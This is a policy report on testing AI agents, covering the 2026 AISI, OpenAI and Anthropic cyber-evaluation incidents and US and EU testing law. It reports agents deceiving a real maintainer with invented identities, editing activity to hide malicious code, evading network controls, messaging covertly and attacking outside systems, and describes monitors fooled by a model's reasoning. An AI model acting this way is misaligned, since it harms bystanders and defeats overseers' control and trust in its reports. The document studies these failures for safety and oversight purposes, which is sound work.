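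Acceptance testing uses a sample of a system's behaviour to decide whether the system is fit for service. This works only if the system in service keeps behaving like the one that passed. Richard and colleagues used 240 published testing practices to identify eight assumptions that agents weaken, three of which concern stability.

| Assumption | How agents weaken it | What continuous testing would add |
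|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials sample the same stable process | Each step affects the next, so small early differences can grow | Many runs from the same starting point, to measure normal variation |
| A test result stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software stays the same | Regular comparison with a frozen copy of the approved agent |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent may reorder its priorities as circumstances change | Records that show why priorities changed |

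In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent tracks ships and aircraft around a naval task group. When a new officer takes over, the agent passes on observations and its own earlier inferences without marking which is which, so the officer may mistake a guess for a sighting. Because nobody has changed the software, the usual rules don't require a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would preserve the system that passed the test, but would also remove the continuity that made it useful.

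Changes in priorities are also hard to judge. When an agent moves a task up the list, an outside observer may not be able to tell whether new intelligence justifies the change or the agent has misunderstood the commander.

Memory can also prolong the effects of hijacking, because false information that an attacker plants in it may influence the agent's plans long after the original message has gone. Richard and colleagues recommend recording where each stored item came from. Staff could then trace the false information and correct every copy, including any that the agent had passed to other agents. Such records are rare because the system has to create them when it stores the information.

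Continuous testing would need many runs to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. Suppose an agent handled 95% of test cases acceptably when the military approved it, and its true rate later fell to 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 430 independent runs at approval and another 430 later. That is practical for a short office task but much harder for an exercise that takes hours and involves officers.

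Testers would also have to examine agents in groups. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, although each model alone had complied less than 3% of the time. Adding an agent to an approved group would therefore mean testing the whole group.

The paper proposes giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named authority responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Approval would become a continuing decision, and commanders could withdraw it if monitoring showed that the agent had moved outside its tested limits. They would also need a tested way to correct the agent or return it to an earlier state quickly enough to matter during an operation.

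Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed a dozen experts chosen through personal contacts. They did not test any agents. Classified programmes may already have solutions, and many of the proposed methods have not been tried in military command. They also leave open how much an agent's behaviour must change before it needs a new test. A low threshold would cause frequent false alarms and take useful systems out of service, while a high one could leave commanders relying on an agent that no longer resembles the one they approved.

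## The July 2026 incident in the UK's cyber tests

AI agents can cause trouble during a test as well as after approval. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations acted on the live internet against people and organisations that had no part in the test. AISI disclosed this on 4 August in its *Incident Report*. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI had never before seen deception and autonomous action this clearly outside a simulation without specifically prompting for it.

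### What the agents did

AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by testing seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in total. In 10 of the runs, it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions beyond the intended scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
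| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the figure of nine affected runs for Mythos 5. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort, so the number of affected runs better indicates how common the behaviour was.

Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the true rate would be 10% to 36%. They weren't entirely independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. The five models with no recorded actions averaged only about nine runs each, too few to show that they would always stay within scope.

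In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer, one of the people who approve changes to the software. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the contribution.

The agent seems to have chosen this project by mistake. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the agent searching the internet for words related to its task and finding a project that it wrongly takes to be part of the exercise. The diagram's timeline covers 34.5 hours.

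Agents also sent harmful files to real people and tried to manipulate other AI systems. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent then briefly accessed. AISI accepts that some actions had a limited real-world effect. It adds that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result, and by a narrow margin.

According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used access that another company's agent had left exposed and opened accounts with outside services. It also made a server carrying attack code reachable from the public internet, but the set-up did not work, and OpenAI knows of no outside system that contacted the server.

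### Why the test allowed it

The agents did not escape from their sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which they ran, and none tried to escape or to attack AISI's own systems. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. It had also arranged for the developers' cyber classifiers to be turned off, as is usual in safeguards-off testing.

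Evaluators had paid a good deal of attention to sandbox escapes. In March 2026, for instance, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out. A strong sandbox offered little protection in July because the agents already had a permitted route to the outside world.

AISI had told the agents which simulated networks to attack and had named several systems as out of bounds. It had not told them what they could do on the internet, or told them not to deceive people. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models needed such instructions when their developers had trained them to behave well.

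In a number of runs, a mistake in the task instructions also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and less acceptable methods. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents went out of scope in some runs even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI was not using a dedicated tool to monitor the evaluation. Staff began checking within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Later that day they disabled all users' access to the models and briefed the NCSC, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

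That was a fast response to the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. An agent that had not used the anonymity network might have gone unnoticed for longer.

AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had a recent reason to reconsider, because its study of cheating describes an agent using an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The study came out on 21 July, four days before this evaluation started.

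### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two of the companies whose models AISI tests had similar failures in 2026. They differed mainly in how the agents reached the internet.

| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Allowed on purpose | Blocked, but agents got around the controls | Left open by mistake |
| How staff found out | General security monitoring, after three days | A security alert, 11 days after agents had regained internet access | A review of old transcripts, months after the earliest case |
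| Known effect | No harm found | Intrusions into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | Four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems |

OpenAI had the most serious containment failure. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents that should have worked separately found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet and break into other companies' systems. An OpenAI team had seen signs of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how extensively the agents communicated, and the company resumed its cyber tests.

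OpenAI's figures support AISI's suspicion about impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Much of the effort was also unnecessary, because many agents already had the answer they needed. They had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scoring program would require more, but OpenAI's version did not.

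Anthropic's incidents took place in test environments that Irregular built. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In one case, the invented name of the target company matched a real web domain, which Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes to a human oversight. An OpenAI model attacked a real website after the same kind of mix-up.

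Anthropic first found three incidents by searching 141,006 runs. That search missed a batch of transcripts, and the company later found a fourth incident in them, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. A government that asks a developer to check its old tests therefore needs to know which records the developer searched.

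Two of the organisations affected by the first three incidents had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* describes this as one of the more important findings, because the models had used fairly basic methods. Evaluators therefore can't count on victims to report a test that has gone wrong.

All three organisations turned to METR for an outside view. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent investigation of the OpenAI models' behaviour on 26 August. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. AISI announced that it intended to have METR review AISI's incident, and was still settling the scope in August.

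### Whether the tests or the models were at fault

Some observers thought that AISI's result reflected the test more than the models. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers had attacked real targets, but he was surprised that AISI had placed no restrictions on their network access.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. In her view, calling this an AI going rogue hides the human decisions that made it possible, and the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

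Out-Law reports a more cynical theory, that the companies disclosed their incidents to show off how powerful their models were. This does not easily explain AISI's disclosure, since the institute has no model to sell and its account revealed its own mistakes.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, took the behaviour itself more seriously. He pointed out that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when those looked useful, even though the developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent this. He called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", apart from the lack of purpose-built monitoring.

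The dispute depends partly on whether the agents took their targets to be real or part of the exercise. If an agent mistakes real people for part of an exercise, a better-designed test might remove the problem. If it would act the same way knowing they were real, the behaviour could also appear when a business or government department gives it a difficult job. In August, AISI said its evidence on this was mixed. It also warned that it had seen few events, under very specific conditions, and could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

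In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because it took at face value Claude's written reasoning, which kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly.

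The company reached this view by editing the evidence in one incident and rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through it. When staff made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

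AISI's own researchers later found a similar pattern when they recreated the July evaluation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers showed it too.

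These experiments are limited because the researchers could not ethically let a model attack real people again. The targets really were simulated, so a model that said so was right even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems sensible, because a model that reaches this conclusion on poor grounds in a test could do the same in real use.

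In Anthropic's replication, which used a faulty task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But newer models are not always better behaved. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

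Willison and Mitchell are right that people created the opportunity. Their explanation is weaker for the runs in which the agent deceived strangers even though it had a legitimate solution available. An evaluator has to fix the test whichever side is right, but only a government that takes the behaviour seriously would also look for it in the agents its own staff use.

### The pause and the restart

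After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before restarting them. AISI reported on 1 October that it had made all three, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation work that week.

The first change was to internet access. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, and it committed to adding them to its cyber ranges as well. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which had been the default for cyber tests.

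AISI also committed to live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an evaluation's scope. The last change was that test designers should assume a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do in that case, and check that each task has a solution within its scope. AISI also began auditing past evaluations for behaviour it might have missed.

The restart was partial, and AISI called the work a first phase. AISI ran Zero Energy offline in November, and a configuration mistake in that test suggests that some problems remain. The test was well contained and the mistake endangered nobody, but the new design checks were supposed to catch this kind of error.

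Developers also made changes. According to the American broadcaster WDEZ, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and internal ones briefly, while EU regulators held talks with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside testers must meet before they can run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI announced a review of how it approves internet access, monitoring and stopping rules in outside tests. A government evaluator's access to a model may therefore come to depend on how well the evaluator can contain it.

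Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, thought the press had lumped together incidents with different causes. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he told Scientific American.

Anthropic checked whether its new monitoring tools would have caught its own incidents. The monitors that watch a run live and block dangerous actions reliably caught them. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Evaluators need monitors that check where an agent's traffic is actually going instead of relying on the agent's reasoning about it.

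In November the Australian government published guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises testers to limit an agent's permissions, use login details that expire quickly, and rehearse emergency shutdowns. It also cautions against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards.

In AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, explicit instructions prevented most but not all attacks on outside targets. On the open internet, the remaining attacks could have reached real systems. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, draws the same lesson from the OpenAI and Anthropic cases and treats the test environment as part of the security boundary.

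### How realistic a test needs to be

Some security experts argue that sealing models off from the internet makes it harder to understand what they can do, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, is among those who think evaluators may have to give some models controlled access to realistic online settings, and even to the internet. Irregular has a commercial interest in such tests, and its own mistakes contributed to several incidents, but the argument should be taken seriously because an offline test can make an agent look weaker than it is.

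The agents in CAISI's tests used the internet mostly to install software, so much of what agents need from it is fairly easy to supply in other ways. An evaluator can provide approved software and saved copies of technical documents without letting the agent contact strangers. This takes work, and the evaluator may not anticipate a tool that the agent would have found for itself.

The lack of internet access matters mainly when a model fails. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy without the internet, so AISI did not need an online test to establish that it could. A failure offline would have been harder to interpret. Evaluators can therefore begin with a sealed test, read the transcripts of failed runs, and add only the resources that the agent lacked. For example, if a model fails because it couldn't download a program, they can install the program and run the test again.

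Open access also becomes riskier when an evaluation needs repeated runs. At the rate seen with Mythos 5 in July, ten independent runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one with unsanctioned actions (1 − 0.79¹⁰). Measuring a success rate precisely takes more than ten runs, so an evaluator who tried to do it under those conditions would almost certainly expose outsiders to an attack.

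Some abilities, such as deceiving people, are difficult to measure in a sealed environment. A simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. Paid volunteers would be more realistic, but knowing they are in a study might make them more suspicious than usual. A government could accept that uncertainty in most cases. It would need a much stronger reason to let an agent practise deception on members of the public who had not agreed to take part.

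## The law behind government testing in the United States and the European Union

The law determines what a government evaluator can do if a developer refuses to hand over a closed model before release. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 invites companies to cooperate, but the framework for cooperation is secret. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand access to a model and fine a company that withholds it. The Commission may soon open its first formal investigations, after agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organisations.

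### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House's text of the order, gave three departments 60 days to set up a system for testing these models: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA collects foreign intelligence from communications, and CISA helps protect civilian networks.

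The departments had to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting others in the Department of War, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording doesn't make clear whether "determination" means setting the threshold or deciding whether each model meets it, but an intelligence agency makes the final decision in either case.

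The order does not mention CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, is consulted on the system's design but is not among those the NSA director consults on the determination. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it. CAISI's remit, however, includes biological and chemical risks.

Vinh Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* that the definition of a covered frontier model is the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. Scores depend heavily on test settings such as the token budget and scaffold, so the same model could fall below a threshold in one test and above it in another unless those two settings are fixed along with the threshold.

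A fixed threshold would also cover more models as the technology improved. A threshold that only the best American models reach today might soon cover foreign models that anyone can download, and the developers of those models have little reason to volunteer for an American review.

### Early access and trusted partners

The order also required a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and the developer and the government can then choose these partners together. Trusted partners are organisations, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that receive a model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community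 banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still meet its terms. The period ends at the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* says a leaked earlier draft allowed 90 days.

Whether 30 days is enough depends mostly on what the evaluators have prepared. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take about 21 days one after another, or about two days in parallel. Evaluators who had to build a network first would run out of time, because AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy.

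The order does not require the version that goes on sale to be the one that was tested. A later version can be more capable, as AISI found with Mythos Preview. A government could ask the developer to declare any further training and then repeat a small set of tests just before release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could also attract attackers. The order provides no new money, and the service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have to develop the benchmark.

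### How voluntary the American system is

Section 3 ends with a clause that it must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway without an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

But companies cannot opt out of being assessed or labeled. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA can assess any model and does not have to tell the developer the result. It quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute: "Being labeled a ‘covered frontier model’ isn’t voluntary at all." He is right, though the label alone imposes no duty under the order. The NSA also generally needs the developer's help to test a closed model before release.

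The government's other actions have put more pressure on companies. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says that an Amazon report about a jailbreak apparently prompted it. The article adds that the decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and that export law was not designed for this purpose.

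Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because any company that refuses a request now does so knowing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

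The two episodes are good evidence that companies face pressure to comply, but weaker evidence about the framework itself, because both took place before the August deadline and outsiders do not know what the final version contains. Anthropic's case shows that the government can use an existing law to take a model off the market without creating a formal permit.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Evaluators would need to record the model version, the settings, the results and their uncertainty, because a judge could not assess a decision based on a capability test without that record.

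### A secret framework and a quieter testing centre

The White House finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official confirmed this on 3 August but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials met companies the next day to go over the framework. They planned to give the details only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

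Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House framework was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, the companies already taking part may know most of what it contains. But a company that had not been briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports critics' concern that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

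CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. No public version appears to have been released by early December. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both pieces present the same critic's argument.

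Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order.

The centre still published some assessments during the pause. NIST lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released two weeks after Trump signed the order. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July and a rating of GLM-5.3 in September. All three models are Chinese. The centre may have kept publishing on foreign models while withholding its findings on new American ones, but nobody has confirmed such a rule.

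By November the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. It had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

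Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and unless the results were published, the public would struggle to tell whether political pressure had changed them.

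The testing continues. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but that no federal agency or AI company is legally required to act on its advice. The order has changed little in this respect, since it does not require anyone to delay a release because of a bad test result.

Members of Congress have asked for explanations. Representative Ro Khanna sent a letter in August about CAISI's unpublished assessments, and several senators wrote to the administration for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require tests of some models before release.

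Some of the bodies with a role under the order are also in an uncertain position. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was missing from public discussion of a new White House task force on AI. Experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, is also the temporary head of the Office of the National Cyber Director and has other AI duties, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA director may therefore consult a less varied group of people on the threshold than the order's long list of offices suggests.

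In late September, Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, so the accord does not replace government tests.

### Reasons to classify test results

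Governments have good reasons for keeping cyber tests secret. Attackers could use detailed results to choose a model for attacking a particular kind of system. The test tasks may be even more sensitive, because a realistic task can involve a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. A government that based its threshold on its own hacking operations might also reveal what those operations can do.

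Secrecy also protects the test from the companies, because developers can train a model on tasks they know. A model can also learn the answers from public documents. NIST therefore keeps the data for its AITE programme private.

These are strong arguments for hiding the tasks and perhaps the results on individual tasks. They do not justify hiding how a company joins the framework, how long reviews last or what happens to a model above the threshold, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from learning these rules.

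AISI's account of Zero Energy suggests that a government can disclose quite a lot without helping attackers. The institute disclosed its results, the network's defences and its own mistake, but not how to repeat the attack.

### What secrecy costs

An error in a classified test could easily go unnoticed. The published tests had faulty instructions, loopholes in scoring and errors in reporting. The evaluators found many of these faults themselves, and the NSA may be just as careful. But when a test is published, readers can correct their conclusions or at least discount a doubtful result.

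Even a few faulty tasks could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classified benchmark has 40 tasks and a model counts as covered if it solves at least half. The model solves 19, or 47.5%, so it isn't covered. If three of the tasks it failed were impossible because of missing files, it solved 19 of 37 valid tasks, or 51%, and should have been covered. An outside reviewer with access to the failed transcripts might spot the missing files quickly.

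The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that after something goes wrong, a hidden evaluation cannot help people determine whether the cause was a mistake in using the model or a problem that nobody could have foreseen. Cato also objects that the public will not learn the criteria, the names of the trusted partners or the reasoning behind a decision.

Secrecy can keep the results from people who could use them. The critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* notes that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance. Feedback on safeguards is of little use if the engineers who maintain them are not allowed to read it. The order permits agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the NSA could at least prepare an unclassified version.

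Researchers and other governments also lose a common baseline for comparing later models. AISI's public figures let outsiders follow models' progress from one range to the next. Officials could follow the same trend in a classified series, but independent researchers could not check it or use it to plan defences.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" rather than verifiable evidence. Independent assessors could provide some of this evidence for classified tests. They would need security clearances and access to the tasks, the scoring rules and a sample of transcripts. They could then publish whether they agreed with the result, how uncertain they thought it was and which records they had not seen.

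An outside assessor with no stake in the result has less reason to overlook a mistake than the agency that made it. Assessors would need the right to publish disagreements, since one who could only complain in private would add little to the agency's own review. Even then, the agency could choose friendly assessors, and the public would still have to trust people whose evidence it could not read.

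### The EU's power to test models

The EU's AI Act instead sets public rules backed by legal penalties. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models.

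A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the figure before training finishes. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since a smaller, more efficient model might be better at hacking than a larger one. A threshold based on tested ability, like the American one, is closer to what officials want to know, but whether a model meets it depends on the test used.

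Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the models misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI Office has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

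The Commission usually starts by asking a company for documents and information. If the answers do not show whether the company has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can do the work itself or have the Commission appoint independent experts. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

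If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or order the company to withdraw it. The maximum fine is usually 3% of the company's annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation can also lead to a fine.

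The Act also does not require a company to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, or set aside time for government testing before launch. European officials may therefore have stronger powers than American ones but begin their tests later, when the model is already in use.

### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluations

The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a more detailed Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their legal duties, while companies that don't sign must show this another way. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

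The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always examine four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter therefore calls for evidence on a much wider range of dangers than section 3 of the American order does.

Signatories have to test what a model can do and, where relevant, what it tends to do. Their tests should be valid and reproducible, and should guard against a model deliberately underperforming. They should also bring out about as much ability as a realistic attacker could, which includes using suitable tools, scaffolds and computing budgets. These requirements correspond to several problems in the published tests, especially scores that rise when evaluators allow more text.

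The Code also requires outside evaluators in addition to the company's own staff. A company can do without them only if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite a proper search. The evaluators need adequate time, information and access to the model. After release, signatories should also give independent researchers suitable access to the model, including versions with few safeguards.

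Both exceptions could become important. The claim that a new model is as safe as an old one depends on tests, and agents' abilities have sometimes jumped sharply between versions. Qualified cyber evaluators are also scarce, since even GPT-6 Astra's system card included outside cyber results from only one company. The AI Office could limit the use of these exceptions by asking for evidence that they apply.

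Under the Code, the developer selects the outside evaluator, which does not have to be a public body. An outside evaluation gives the government more evidence than an internal test, but it is less independent than an evaluation by the AI Office. Most of the evidence is not public. Signatories give the AI Office a detailed report on each model and publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

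### The expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major use of these powers concerns failures during testing. In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents in which their agents attacked outside organisations, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. According to Stanciuc, the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

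On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies. As of early December, the investigations had not formally begun and there was no finding of wrongdoing.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which on a plain reading exempts much of what happens inside a laboratory. OpenAI has a fairly strong argument that the exclusion applies to the Hugging Face intrusion, because it attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that it never meant to release.

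The opposing argument starts from the duty to assess systemic risks, including risks from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission might argue that if a company already sells models with systemic risk, the company's duties also cover how it develops and tests related models. Anthropic and OpenAI could reply that this would make the exclusion almost meaningless for the largest developers.

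The Act's exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The phrase seems to fit agents acting on the live internet, but neither company meant its agents to attack real organisations, so lawyers could argue that the tests were simulations that went wrong. The exclusion would also be harder to claim for any model already on sale when the company tested it.

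The outcome matters to government evaluators because they often test models before release. If the exclusion covers all such testing, the AI Office could have trouble acting on poor containment until a similar failure involved a marketed model. If the Act applies to internal tests, the office could ask for containment plans and monitoring records much earlier. The people an agent might attack need protection whether or not the model is on the market, because the danger to them is the same.

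Penalties could also discourage companies from finding and disclosing incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts, and a company that fears a fine may search less carefully. The Commission could reduce this problem by treating prompt disclosure more leniently than concealment. But if it dropped every case in which a company came forward, disclosure would excuse even serious negligence.

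### The American, European and British systems compared

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's powers, so AISI depends on developers' goodwill.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers offer unreleased models | The Commission can demand access | Developers offer unreleased models |
| Time | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No reserved period before release | No published fixed period |
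| Compulsion | None in the order, but export controls can remove a model | Fines and limits on sale | None |
| Independence | The NSA decides, and CAISSI staff informally report to the White House | The Commission both tests and punishes, but can appoint outside experts | AISI is part of a government department |
| Publication | The framework and benchmark are secret | The rules are public, but developers' full reports are not | AISI publishes many results and some of its own failures |

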